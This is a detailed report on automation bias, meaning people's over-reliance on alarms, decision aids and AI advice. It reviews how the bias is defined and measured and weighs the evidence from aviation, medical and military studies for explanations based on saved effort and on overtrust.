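# Automation bias: what it is, whether it is inherent, and how the source of advice affects it

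## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's alerts or advice instead of checking other available information, and to make errors as a result. Psychologists began studying it under that name in the 1990s, largely in aviation, and it has since become a concern in medicine, military command and the use of AI systems. The machine is a decision aid, meaning any system, from a simple alarm to a language model, that alerts or advises a person who makes the decision. The errors are puzzling because that person is free to disagree with the aid and often has the means to catch its mistakes. Some researchers think people make these errors because they are saving attention, and some blame excessive trust in machines, while others regard much of the effect as sensible reliance or ordinary advice-following.

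### The engine-fire simulation

An early and often cited example comes from a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared how airline crews handled an engine emergency with electronic or paper checklists. In the usual summary, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of pilots with a traditional one.

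Those percentages rest on very few people. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, put the simulation's sample at twelve crews from one airline. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, went back to the video tapes and gives the breakdown: four two-person crews for each of three checklists. (Segal credits the engine counts to Mosier alone, but the design, the year and the figures match.)

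The emergency came just after take-off from San Francisco. An "Engine Fire" light and an audible warning came on for nine seconds. The crew of another aircraft reported a bird strike over the radio. No other instrument showed a fire, but both engines had lost power, the right one badly, and the pilots had to decide what to do with them before returning to land. Four crews used a paper checklist. Four used a touch screen on which they acknowledged each item before the system verified it. The remaining four used a screen that scanned the aircraft automatically, marked finished items in green and left the crew only the items that it found incomplete or could not sense.

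One of the four crews with the paper checklist shut down an engine, as did two of the four with the acknowledging screen and three of the four with the automatic screen, though one of those three restarted the engine at once. The famous 75% therefore represents three of four crews. If the checklist made no difference and four of the eight paper and automatic crews would have shut down an engine in any case, three or more of those four would fall in the automatic group by chance about a quarter of the time (17/70).

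Segal also had doubts about the measure. He describes the error in one place as shutting down the left engine, when the real trouble was in the right, and in another as shutting down either engine. All twelve crews landed safely, and an experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit gave the automatic crews the highest overall ratings. Segal also points out that a quick return to the runway is arguably the best response to a bird strike at low altitude, and five of the six fastest crews had electronic checklists.

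The story has also changed in later accounts. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, write that the checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, but Segal's description of the method mentions no such advice. Mosier and colleagues' own explanation was that an automatic checklist leads crews to rely on it for the state of the aircraft, which discourages them from gathering information. Consistent with this, crews with more automatic checklists discussed fewer pieces of information. The study illustrates the concern about automation bias well, but it is a poor basis for estimating how large the bias is.

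### Omission errors, commission errors and complacency

A commission error is following wrong advice from a decision aid when available evidence contradicts it. A nearly textbook example is a crew shutting down an engine because of a fire warning that has since gone out, with no other sign of fire. An omission error is missing a problem because the decision aid did not report it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot flying on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan.

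An experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, produced both errors under much more controlled conditions. In it, 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and responded whenever one of four gauges entered its red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students learned at the start that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

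Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt at six and a wrong instruction at another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, while students without the aid, who saw the same gauges and map, missed an average of 0.18. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. This is stronger evidence than that from the engine fire because the groups were larger, both groups faced the same events, and the right answer was on the screen each time.

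Complacency is a related idea that the literature does not clearly separate from automation bias. It means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A guard who stops checking a bank of screens may be complacent for months before anything goes wrong. Because complacency can exist without any error, researchers can study it by recording where people look. However, nobody should check a near-perfect alarm every second, so judging someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough.

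Researchers disagree about where automation bias ends and complacency begins. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency, which would exclude omission errors from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues include both types of error, but think cases in which people never consult the contrary evidence resemble complacency. They call these cases weak automation bias, and use "strong" for cases in which people know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. In this report, omission and commission errors both count as automation bias, and complacency is the reduced monitoring that may lead to them.

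Complacency also does not require a high opinion of the machine. The aid in Skitka's study was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave. The students who used it estimated both figures at about 81 or 82%, yet they still missed events that it failed to announce.

### Where the definitions differ

Most later work builds on a definition from Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in highly automated cockpits, they use the term for omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, the pilot relies on an alert as a mental shortcut instead of checking carefully.

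In 2004 Mary Cummings, who works on military decision support, defined automation bias as occurring when a person accepts a computer's solution as correct and "disregards or does not search for contradictory information". Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 systematic review uses the term more loosely for the tendency to over-rely on automation. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by a large international group of experts, uses it to mean a tendency to trust the outputs of AI systems without enough scrutiny. Policy writing generally follows this broad usage. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, covers over-reliance on AI systems in general, with harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

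Definitions of automation bias differ on whether the term refers to a habit of mind or to the errors that result from it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) use it both ways in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, equating automation bias with the errors and, a sentence later, describing the errors as the result of a tendency. Counting errors is enough to measure the bias only if the term means the errors. A habit of mind is harder to measure this way because the errors can have other causes. For example, a tired pilot can misread a gauge without any influence from automation.

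Definitions also differ on whether contrary evidence must be available. Jovchevski and colleagues think it must. On their view, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias only if something else, such as the flight instruments, contradicts it. They add that the person must have had a fair chance to use the evidence, so they don't apply the term to the Israeli military analysts who reportedly approved targets from an AI system called Lavender within seconds. If the analysts had no time to verify anything, they argue, the fault was in how the army used the system. This diagnosis seems right, because trying to improve the analysts' judgement wouldn't help if they had no time to use it.

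Another question is how much over-reliance the term should cover. For example, a pilot might turn left because the navigation system recommends it, without ever looking at the chart. The table classifies three versions of this event.

| Definition | Left is wrong, and the chart shows it | Left is wrong, and nothing in the cockpit shows it | Left is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues | Automation bias | No: there was nothing to check | No: there was no error |
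| Cummings | Automation bias | Yes on the wording: the pilot did not search | Yes on the wording |
| Goddard and colleagues | Yes, if the system's record did not justify unchecked use | Same test | Same test |
| International AI Safety Report | Automation bias | Yes, if the pilot ought to have looked | Yes, if the pilot ought to have looked |

The entries for Cummings are open to dispute. Jovchevski and colleagues read her definition as requiring contrary evidence even more strictly than the one from Mosier's group. But her wording also includes someone who never searches for such evidence, whether or not a search would have found any.

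All definitions of automation bias include the case where someone follows an aid into a wrong turn with the chart in plain view. The broad definitions also include habits of relying on an aid that have not yet caused harm, which suits a regulator who wants to act before an accident. They are harder to test because someone must first decide how much scrutiny was enough. From here on, this report uses the term in its narrow sense, for cases where a person relied on the aid instead of checking other available information and an error followed.

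### Error rates and switching rates

The most direct measure compares how often a group with the aid and a group without it miss the same events. When Skitka measured omissions this way, students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it didn't flag (2.44 of 6) and students without it missed 3%, so the aid raised the miss rate by about 38 percentage points.

Across all 100 events, the aided students did better than the unaided students, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Experiments on automation bias are designed to focus on moments when the aid fails, so an aid can be well worth having even if the effect at those moments is large.

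Commission errors are harder to measure. Skitka gives no unaided rate for them, on the ground that nobody can follow an instruction that was never given, but people sometimes take the same wrong action unprompted. In the engine fire, 25% of crews with a paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75% of those with the automatic checklist. Even at face value, then, the automatic checklist could account for at most the difference between the two rates. Without such a baseline, a count of commission errors includes people who would have gone wrong anyway as well as people who erred because of the aid.

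To measure a switching rate, researchers record each person's answer before and after the advice. When the advice is wrong, the rate is the share of initially right answers that people change to wrong ones. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans and the software is wrong about 20 of them. The radiologist first reads 15 of those 20 correctly, then changes 6 of those 15 to match the software. The switching rate is 6/15, or 40%. Dividing by all 100 scans would give 6% for the same behaviour, so rates from two studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Studies should also report switches from wrong to right after good advice, because a person who never switches will never benefit from the advice.

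One drawback of this method is that people who have just committed to an answer may defend it. Another is that in much real work, nobody records a first opinion before the alert appears. Switching rates suit studies of diagnosis and estimation but are of little use for studying a pilot who is watching gauges.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice, and a count of switches loses that information. Psychologists who study advice-taking use a ratio instead:

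weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight given to advice is how far the person moved from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 out of a possible 20, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. Equivalently, the final estimate is a weighted average of the first estimate and the advice, and the ratio is the weight on the advice.

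The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It is negative when a person moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 when a person overshoots it. If the first estimate is 40, the advice 41 and the final answer 43, the ratio is 3, which reflects the small denominator more than the person's trust in the adviser. Researchers often drop such cases or set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and the average can depend on which they choose.

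A high weight is also no proof of bias. Suppose that the person's errors and the adviser's are independent and that neither leans systematically high or low. Write s for the typical size of the person's error and a for the adviser's, both as standard deviations. The weight that makes the final estimate most accurate on average is then

best weight = s² / (s² + a²)

If the person is typically off by 20 and the adviser by 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8, so the person who stopped at 50 in the example above would have relied on the advice too little. If the two accuracies were reversed, the best weight would be 0.2, and the same answer would mean they relied on it too much. Weight of advice therefore describes behaviour, and we can call that behaviour an error only if we also know how good the adviser is.

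### Separating the machine from the advice

None of these measures shows that the results depend on the aid being a machine. Skitka's aided students missed events that the aid did not announce, but they might have missed as many with a human assistant who called out 94 events in 100, because people tend to watch less closely when someone helpful is watching for them. The experiment did not test this possibility because it included no human assistant.

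The missing comparison is between identical advice under two labels. What counts is the presumed source, meaning who or what the person believes gave the advice, whoever really produced it. The source effect is the resulting difference in behaviour. For wrong advice:

source effect = P(follow wrong advice, machine label) − P(follow wrong advice, human label)

Here P is the proportion of people, or of occasions, for which the wrong advice prevails. Suppose 10% of people give a certain wrong answer without help, and 40% give it after a machine recommends it. The gap is 30 percentage points, but only the part that depends on the advice coming from a machine is automation bias in the strong, machine-specific sense. If 40% also give the wrong answer when the same words appear under a colleague's name, the source effect is zero, and people were simply following advice. If the colleague's figure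 is 25%, the source effect is 15 points. If it is 55%, the source effect is minus 15 points, and people resisted the machine more than they resisted the colleague.

The algebra is short. Let M, H and U stand for the rate of the wrong answer under the machine label, under the human label and with no advice at all. Then

M − U = (M − H) + (H − U)

An experiment with an unaided control group measures the left side, M − U. On the right, M − H is the source effect, and H − U is the effect of receiving the same bad advice from a person. The experiment measures U but not H, so it gives the sum of the two effects but not the size of each, however many participants it has.

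A fair test of the source effect should keep the wording, timing and stated accuracy of the advice the same under the human and machine labels. The adviser's stated expertise should also be the same, because a comparison of "an advanced diagnostic system" with "a student" varies expertise as well as whether the adviser is a machine. Participants must also believe the label. The experiment should include both right and wrong advice, because people who follow the machine label more in both cases have a general preference for machines, which hurts their decisions when the machine is wrong and helps when it is right. The opposite tendency, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is to discount a machine's advice when following it would give better results.

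Omission errors can be tested in the same way, by comparing how many events people miss when they believe a machine is monitoring with how many they miss when they believe a person is. The same events go unannounced in both cases.

### Three claims inside the word "inherent"

In this report, "inherent automation bias" refers to the claim that people favour advice because a machine gives it, regardless of its quality or their experience with it. People who call the bias inherent may mean any of three separate claims. This report introduces that division, which is not standard in the literature.

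- The effect is specific to machines. This requires a source effect above zero, and only a comparison of labels can establish it.
- The effect appears in novices and experts alike. The test is to give the same task to people with different amounts of skill in it, or of practice with the aid.
- The effect resists correction. Evidence for this comes from training, warnings and changes of design that leave the error rate where it was.

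Any of these claims can be true without the others. If people rely on any adviser who is usually right, human or not, the resulting errors could be universal and hard to correct without being specific to machines. A preference for machines could also be real but fade after the aid's first visible mistake. A finding that professionals make commission errors bears only on the claim about experts, though people often cite it when they call the bias inherent.

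The engine-fire study is in that position. Its pilots were working airline crews with a full day of practice in the simulator, so a lack of flying experience does not explain their errors. But the study compared only checklist designs. It did not include novices, give any crew the same prompts from a human colleague instead of the machine, or try to eliminate the error through training.

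## The view that people use machines to save attention

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues explain automation bias as a by-product of saving mental effort. They start from psychology's cognitive miser hypothesis, the general idea that people tend to make decisions in whatever way takes the least thinking. Reading an alert takes less effort than reading several instruments and working out what they mean together. When the alert is nearly always right, it usually leads to the same decision, so people come to use it instead of checking the instruments. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

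The main strength of this account is that it explains automation bias without assuming that people are reckless or in awe of computers. Mosier and colleagues observed in 1996 that decision aids often cut short the decision-making of even very experienced people. This would be expected if people learn to rely on aids to save attention, because an experienced pilot has seen many correct alerts and few false ones.

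In a 2000 paper, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared this explanation with the idea that people defer to machines as authorities. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise the paper as attributing the bias to limits on how people process information. People who believed that computers have superior judgement did make more commission errors, but the link was fairly weak. In earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted compliance in a task where all the relevant data were easy to get. Skitka and colleagues concluded that beliefs about the machine matter less, and effort matters more, as other information becomes harder to get.

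### From the cue to the error

An omission error begins well before the missed event, when a person learns that the aid announces nearly every event and starts looking at the instruments less often. They then take silence from the aid to mean that all is well. When an event occurs without an alert, nobody is reading the gauge that shows it, and in Skitka's task the gauge returned to normal by itself after ten seconds. Avoiding this error takes constant effort and catches few additional events. The eight simulated flights lasted about 67 minutes in total, so a student who independently watched the gauges and map throughout, while also steering with a joystick, would have caught one extra event roughly every eleven minutes.

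A commission error begins with an alert that recommends an action. Without an aid, a person has to notice that something is odd, look for the cause and choose a response. The alert lets the person skip all three steps, and they either glance at the gauge that contradicts it or don't read it at all. Here too, checking rarely finds a mistake. Six of the 94 instructions in Skitka's experiment were wrong, so a student would have had to verify about sixteen, on average, to catch one.

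Saved effort explains commission errors less well than omission errors, though. Students followed 65% of the wrong instructions and missed 41% of the unannounced events. If saving effort were the main cause, the first figure should be lower than the second, because verifying an instruction meant looking at one known place on the same screen, which takes much less effort than monitoring everything for an hour. Low stakes may account for some of this, since Skitka describes no penalty for a needless button press. Habit may account for more, since most students had followed dozens of correct instructions before a wrong one came. But the students may also have seen the contrary reading and discounted it, which Skitka examined in separate scenario studies.

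### What the students gained and lost

In Skitka's data, aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid gave a correct prompt, compared with 71.85 for unaided students, a gain of about 11. On the 12 events where the aid failed, aided students averaged about 5.6 correct responses and unaided students about 11.8, calculated by subtraction, a loss of about 6. Overall, the aided group led by about five correct responses.

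If the gain per good prompt and the loss per failure stayed the same, the aid would improve the total score until it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which may be fair for button presses but not for engine fires. The journal version of the experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), has a different emphasis. Its abstract says that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events where the aid failed, but in the NASA report, participants with the aid had higher overall scores.

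If the aid saved students effort, it is unclear where that effort went. Students with the aid did not steer significantly better than students without it, although steering needed the most constant attention. They also rated the session as equally difficult and said they tried equally hard. These results do not refute the saved-effort account, because people can save effort without spending it on something else, and the questions about effort covered steering well and responding fast, not checking. But Skitka did not record where the students looked, so the reduced checking was inferred from the fact that students with the aid missed more events.

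A questionnaire that the students filled in afterwards gives some evidence of what they were thinking. The table shows the correlations between their answers and their errors. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a positive one means that students who scored higher on the question made more errors.

| Skitka's aided students (39 people) | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the aid made their responses more accurate | 0.44 | 0.59 |
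| Said the aid let them off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of events with a wrong instruction | −0.35 | −0.44 |

Skitka's commentary appears to read the last two rows backwards. She writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable were the least likely to make errors, and calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory. But these rows concern estimates of how often the aid failed. A negative correlation then means that students who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, so those who thought it more reliable made more. Unless Skitka reversed the scores before the analysis, which the labels do not suggest, the contradiction disappears. (There is a similar slip nearby, where she gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%. Missing 2.44 of six leaves 59%, and 65%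 is the rate of commission errors.)

On this reading, the correlations are compatible with saved effort, because someone who thinks an aid is more reliable has less reason to check it. They are also compatible with errors caused by too much trust. The strongest correlation in the table points more specifically to saved effort, since it suggests that the students who followed the most wrong instructions had treated monitoring as the aid's job. However, the students answered after the session, and those who had relied on the aid might describe it as something to rely on, whatever their original reason.

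People can hand over responsibility to other people as well as to machines. Aviation Today lists social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone, as one proposed cause of the students' errors. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. She nevertheless concludes that the bias is unique to automated settings, although her own experiment included no human assistant.

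### The study of professional pilots

In 1998 Mosier and colleagues looked for the same errors in professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The simulated flights included opportunities for omission and commission errors. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them that an engine fire has five other indicators besides the message on the alerting system. The system later reported a false fire.

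Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This is better evidence of a commission error than the earlier checklist simulation, in which both engines really had lost power. Few pilots would shut down an engine with no sign of trouble, so the shutdown rate without the message must have been low. It is unknown how many would have shut down an engine after a false warning from a human flight engineer.

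Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that the pilots also justified the shutdown by "remembering" several other indications of fire, none of which had been present. She calls this phantom memory and treats it as a case of people seeing what they expect to see. On the saved-effort account, the alert led the pilots to expect signs of fire, and they did not look closely enough to correct that expectation. The false memories could also have formed later, when the pilots had to explain their decision. In either case, pilots may not know that they skipped a check, so asking them is a poor way to measure checking.

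Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than the less experienced ones. This is easier to explain if people stop checking a machine after years of reliable service than if the errors come from a lack of skill.

The researchers also tried to increase checking by making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When they reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The account predicts this association between checking and errors, but these pilots may also have been more careful in general. The experiment could have separated the two explanations if the accountability treatment had worked.

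A later experiment by Mosier and four colleagues comes closer to showing that how much people check depends on the time and effort it takes. When indicators disagreed, pilots generally took longer, consulted more information and double-checked more of it. Under pressure to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate. So pilots find fewer contradictions when time is short, though they do respond to those they find.

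### How trouble-free use lowers attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a model in 2010 that combines complacency and automation bias and describes how they develop over time. It starts with what they call complacency potential, a person's tendency to become less attentive when working with a particular system. This tendency depends on features of the system, such as how reliable and consistent it has been. It also depends on the person's attitudes to technology and on the situation, including workload and competing tasks.

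When the tendency is strong, a person pays less attention to the raw information. They may stop consulting an instrument, or look at it without taking in what it shows. As long as the aid works, this has no bad consequences, which strengthens the tendency. If the aid then fails, the person may miss a problem that it doesn't flag (an omission error) or follow its wrong advice (a commission error). Noticing a failure lowers the person's trust in the aid and brings their attention back to the raw information.

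Such a loop could sustain itself. Suppose an aid is wrong in 6% of cases and a person discovers its mistakes only by checking. Someone who checks every case will find a mistake about once in 17 cases, while someone who checks a quarter of them will find one about once in 67. The aid will seem to the second person to make only a quarter as many mistakes, which is a reason to check even less. The loop is weaker where people also discover mistakes through their consequences, as a driver eventually does after a wrong turn.

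In the simplest version of this process, people check an aid less because their estimate of its reliability keeps rising. Skitka's students do not fit this version well, because they underestimated the aid's reliability after an hour of use. However, their instructions had warned them that it would fail, and an hour is short compared with years in a cockpit. People's attention may also adapt without any change in what they would say about the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey allow for this, describing complacency and automation bias as "conscious or unconscious responses" to overtrust.

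That wording shows that their model is not purely about saving effort. In it, excessive trust starts the process and leads to errors through its effect on attention, so Jovchevski and colleagues count it among the overtrust explanations. They also report from the same work that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis. This fits both accounts, since a recommendation saves more work than an analysis and may also carry more authority.

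### Errors when nothing else competes for attention

Early research on automation bias mostly studied situations like flying, where a person has several things to do at once. Many human factors researchers concluded that the bias occurs only under such conditions. If so, a simple explanation would be that people neglect the aid because they need their attention elsewhere.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found, however, that automation bias also appeared in single tasks, usually ones that involved diagnosis instead of monitoring. They searched the literature from 1983 to 2015 and identified 40 studies in which people made errors while using automation, six of them in health care. One example of a single task is reading an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, because the doctor has no second task to attend to. *Black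 Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

Lyell and Coiera answer that checking can itself be demanding. The single tasks in which automation bias appeared typically had high verification complexity, meaning that it took a lot of mental work to check whether the aid was right. A pilot can verify a low-fuel warning with one look at a gauge, but a doctor may have to repeat most of a diagnosis to verify it, which is the work the aid was supposed to save. On this view, people can have a reason to save attention even without a second task.

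Even cockpit instruments can be harder to check than they look. Mosier notes that the relevant data may lie several layers deep in a display, and the same number can mean different things in different modes. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg after its crew had apparently selected the wrong descent mode. They seem to have wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode the setting "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. This was not a clear case of automation bias, because the aircraft was not giving the crew bad advice, but it shows that a glance at the right display may not be enough to catch an error.

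Language models may make this problem worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) argues that when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, people put less effort into forming their own interpretation and become more likely to accept it uncritically. This claim extends reasoning about older automation to language models and is not an experimental result.

The review by Lyell and Coiera is limited evidence because few of its 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition, and comparing different tasks across studies cannot show that difficult checking caused the errors. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) offers a better test. It analysed how 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree used an electronic prescribing system. The students prescribed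 drugs for fictional patients, and one drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. Sometimes they had correct alerts, sometimes no alerts, and sometimes a faulty system that missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. They could look up any drug in a built-in reference and were told to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

Unlike Skitka's, this study recorded checking directly. When students consulted the reference at all, they spent 34% of their time on it if there were no alerts, 27% if the alerts were faulty and 18% if they were correct. Fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when the faulty system was on than when there were no alerts. Students who acted on the false alarm had spent 24% of their time on the reference, compared with 30% for those who did not. These results are close to what the saved-effort account predicts, and the comparison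 between conditions is good reason to think the alerts caused the drop in checking.

The results give less support to the idea that people rely on aids because they are overloaded. Some patients needed three prescriptions and others eight, with more medical details to consider. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the first report on the experiment, found that neither this complexity nor interruptions affected the number of automation bias errors. A further analysis found that students who made omission errors had experienced a lower mental load than those who did not. This does not fit well with Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that reducing mental load might reduce the bias. It fits much better with the idea that people rely on an aid to avoid effort they could have made, because skipping the checks would make the task feel easier.

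Skipped checks cannot explain another finding in the reference logs. With faulty alerts, 46% of students missed the dangerous drug despite opening the page that identified it. The figure without alerts was 35%, so much of this was ordinary difficulty in using the reference. But when the alert was a false alarm, about 46% of students who opened the relevant page still acted on the alert, even though the page contradicted it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that people can look at information without taking it in, and the shorter reading times of students who made errors support this. However, the logs do not show whether a student skimmed the page or read it properly and believed the alert instead.

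## The view that people trust machines more than they deserve

Excessive trust in machines could explain why a medical student would read a reference page that contradicts a false alarm and act on the alarm anyway. On this view, people believe that machines are more objective, consistent or capable than humans, so they give a machine's advice more weight than other evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that overtrust can produce errors whether or not people look at the contrary evidence. Someone who trusts an alarm too much may never open the reference, or may read it and still believe the alarm.

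The overtrust account also explains why the presumed source of advice should matter. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) make this point in a footnote to *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army. They expect people to use any convenient advice as a mental shortcut, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Separately, they describe a "bias toward automation", an initial expectation that automated aids will perform better than human operators. If they are right, saved effort explains why people rely on advice in general, and only the bias toward automation could make them rely more on a machine.

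### Trust, reliance and calibration

Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in automation, borrowed from research on trust between people. She proposed that people trust a machine if it is predictable and dependable, and if they have faith that it will behave as expected in new situations. She also predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly as the machine worked without errors.

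*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not completely determine it. People can therefore rely on a system without trusting it much. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour well but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions.

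Calibrated trust matches the adviser's actual reliability, and overtrust exceeds it. One measure is the gap between the accuracy people expect and the accuracy they get. A person who expects an aid to be right 95% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. By this measure, Skitka's students undertrusted their aid by about 12 points.

People can trust a machine because of its reputation before they have used it. *Credibility and Computing Technology*, an article in a computing magazine, notes that films and novels often portray computers as infallible sidekicks. Reputation can also restore lost trust. People tend to ignore alarms that have often been false, but Dzindolet and colleagues cite work in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced this "cry wolf" effect.

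People's trust in a machine does not always come to match its accuracy as they use it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants performed two flight tasks by hand while an automated system handled a third, monitoring task. The system was correct 87.5% of the time for some participants, 56.25% for others, and alternated between these two levels every ten minutes for the rest. Participants relied on it too much at either constant level, but monitored it appropriately when its reliability varied. A later paper by the same three researchers suggested that the fluctuations had lowered people's trust. If so, consistency affected trust more than accuracy did, since participants relied too much even on a system that was wrong nearly half the time. This explanation is inferred from behaviour, though, and the participants may simply have noticed the changes and paid more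 attention.

Another possible cause of overtrust is opacity, since people who cannot see how a system works may overestimate what it can do. *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, by Madhavan, suggests the opposite. In the experiment, 40 students looked for knives in 400 X-ray images of luggage with the help of an automated screener. Some knew only that they would have an automated aid. Others also learned how it worked, and that it was a recent system whose credibility had not yet been established. The informed students trusted it more (an average rating of 6.90 against 5.59). When the screener was only 70% reliable, they also agreed more often with its reports that a bag was clear (74% against 63%). People may be less impressed by an unexplained machine than by one with a plausible description, even a modest one.

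### What people expect before they use an aid

Dzindolet's group measured such expectations directly, in experiments with students at Cameron University. The students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs included a soldier in camouflage, and the students had to say whether they saw one.

In one experiment, half of the students expected help from a "contrast detector", a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human figure. The other half expected to see the previous participant's decisions. Both groups learned from the instructions that their aid was not perfect. Before they began, the students predicted, on average, that the machine would make 14.19 errors in 200 photographs and the person 46.17, which means they expected the machine to be right 93% of the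 time and the person 77%.

The source of the advice strongly affected expectations, but this does not show that people favour machines over human experts. The human aid was another student who had glimpsed the same photographs, and it is reasonable to think that software might do better.

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that what matters for reliance is how people think the aid compares with themselves. They call the result of this comparison perceived utility, which one can write as a difference:

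perceived utility = estimated reliability of the aid − estimated reliability of one's own judgement

When the difference is positive, people should tend to rely on the aid. This is a sensible rule for many yes-or-no questions. When two judges disagree, the one who is right more often is more likely to be correct, provided that their errors are independent and neither leans towards yes or no.

Under this rule, a belief about machines can also override other evidence. Suppose a student expects to be right about 85% of the photographs. With the average expectations above, the student would defer to the machine (93%) whenever they disagreed, but overrule the human (77%). If both aids were in fact right 75% of the time, the student should overrule both. Deferring to the machine would be a mistake caused entirely by overestimating it, since the student applies the same rule to both aids.

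Dzindolet and colleagues also expect people to overestimate their own ability, as they do in many other settings, which would lead them to ignore aids that are better than they are. The framework therefore predicts too much reliance on aids in some cases and too little in others, depending on whether people misjudge the aid's ability or their own by more.

People also credit machines with qualities other than accuracy. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) studied programs that give advice in a specialised field. Its 84 participants thought these expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as formal rules. Because the arguments were the same, this is better evidence of a belief about machines themselves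 than the predictions about the contrast detector. It does not show that the belief made anyone follow bad advice.

### How readily people accept wrong advice

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999), 36 of 71 participants agreed with an expert system's incorrect advice every time. They reported less mental effort than the others, found the cases easier and remembered less afterwards. Dijkstra concluded that they had trusted the system and hardly studied its advice. He based this on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people either weigh the arguments in a message or go by simpler cues, such as who it comes from.

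Strikingly, half of the participants never disagreed with wrong advice. But the lower effort and poorer recall would also be expected if they were saving attention. They may have skipped studying the advice because they trusted it, or because they found the task dull and wanted the easiest way through it. They might also have agreed with a human adviser just as often.

One of the Fort Sill experiments measured the harm from wrong advice. The students saw the contrast detector's answer before giving their own, and they knew it was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They made errors on 27% of the photographs that the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues call this over-reliance "misuse" and report that it occurred however reliable the detector was.

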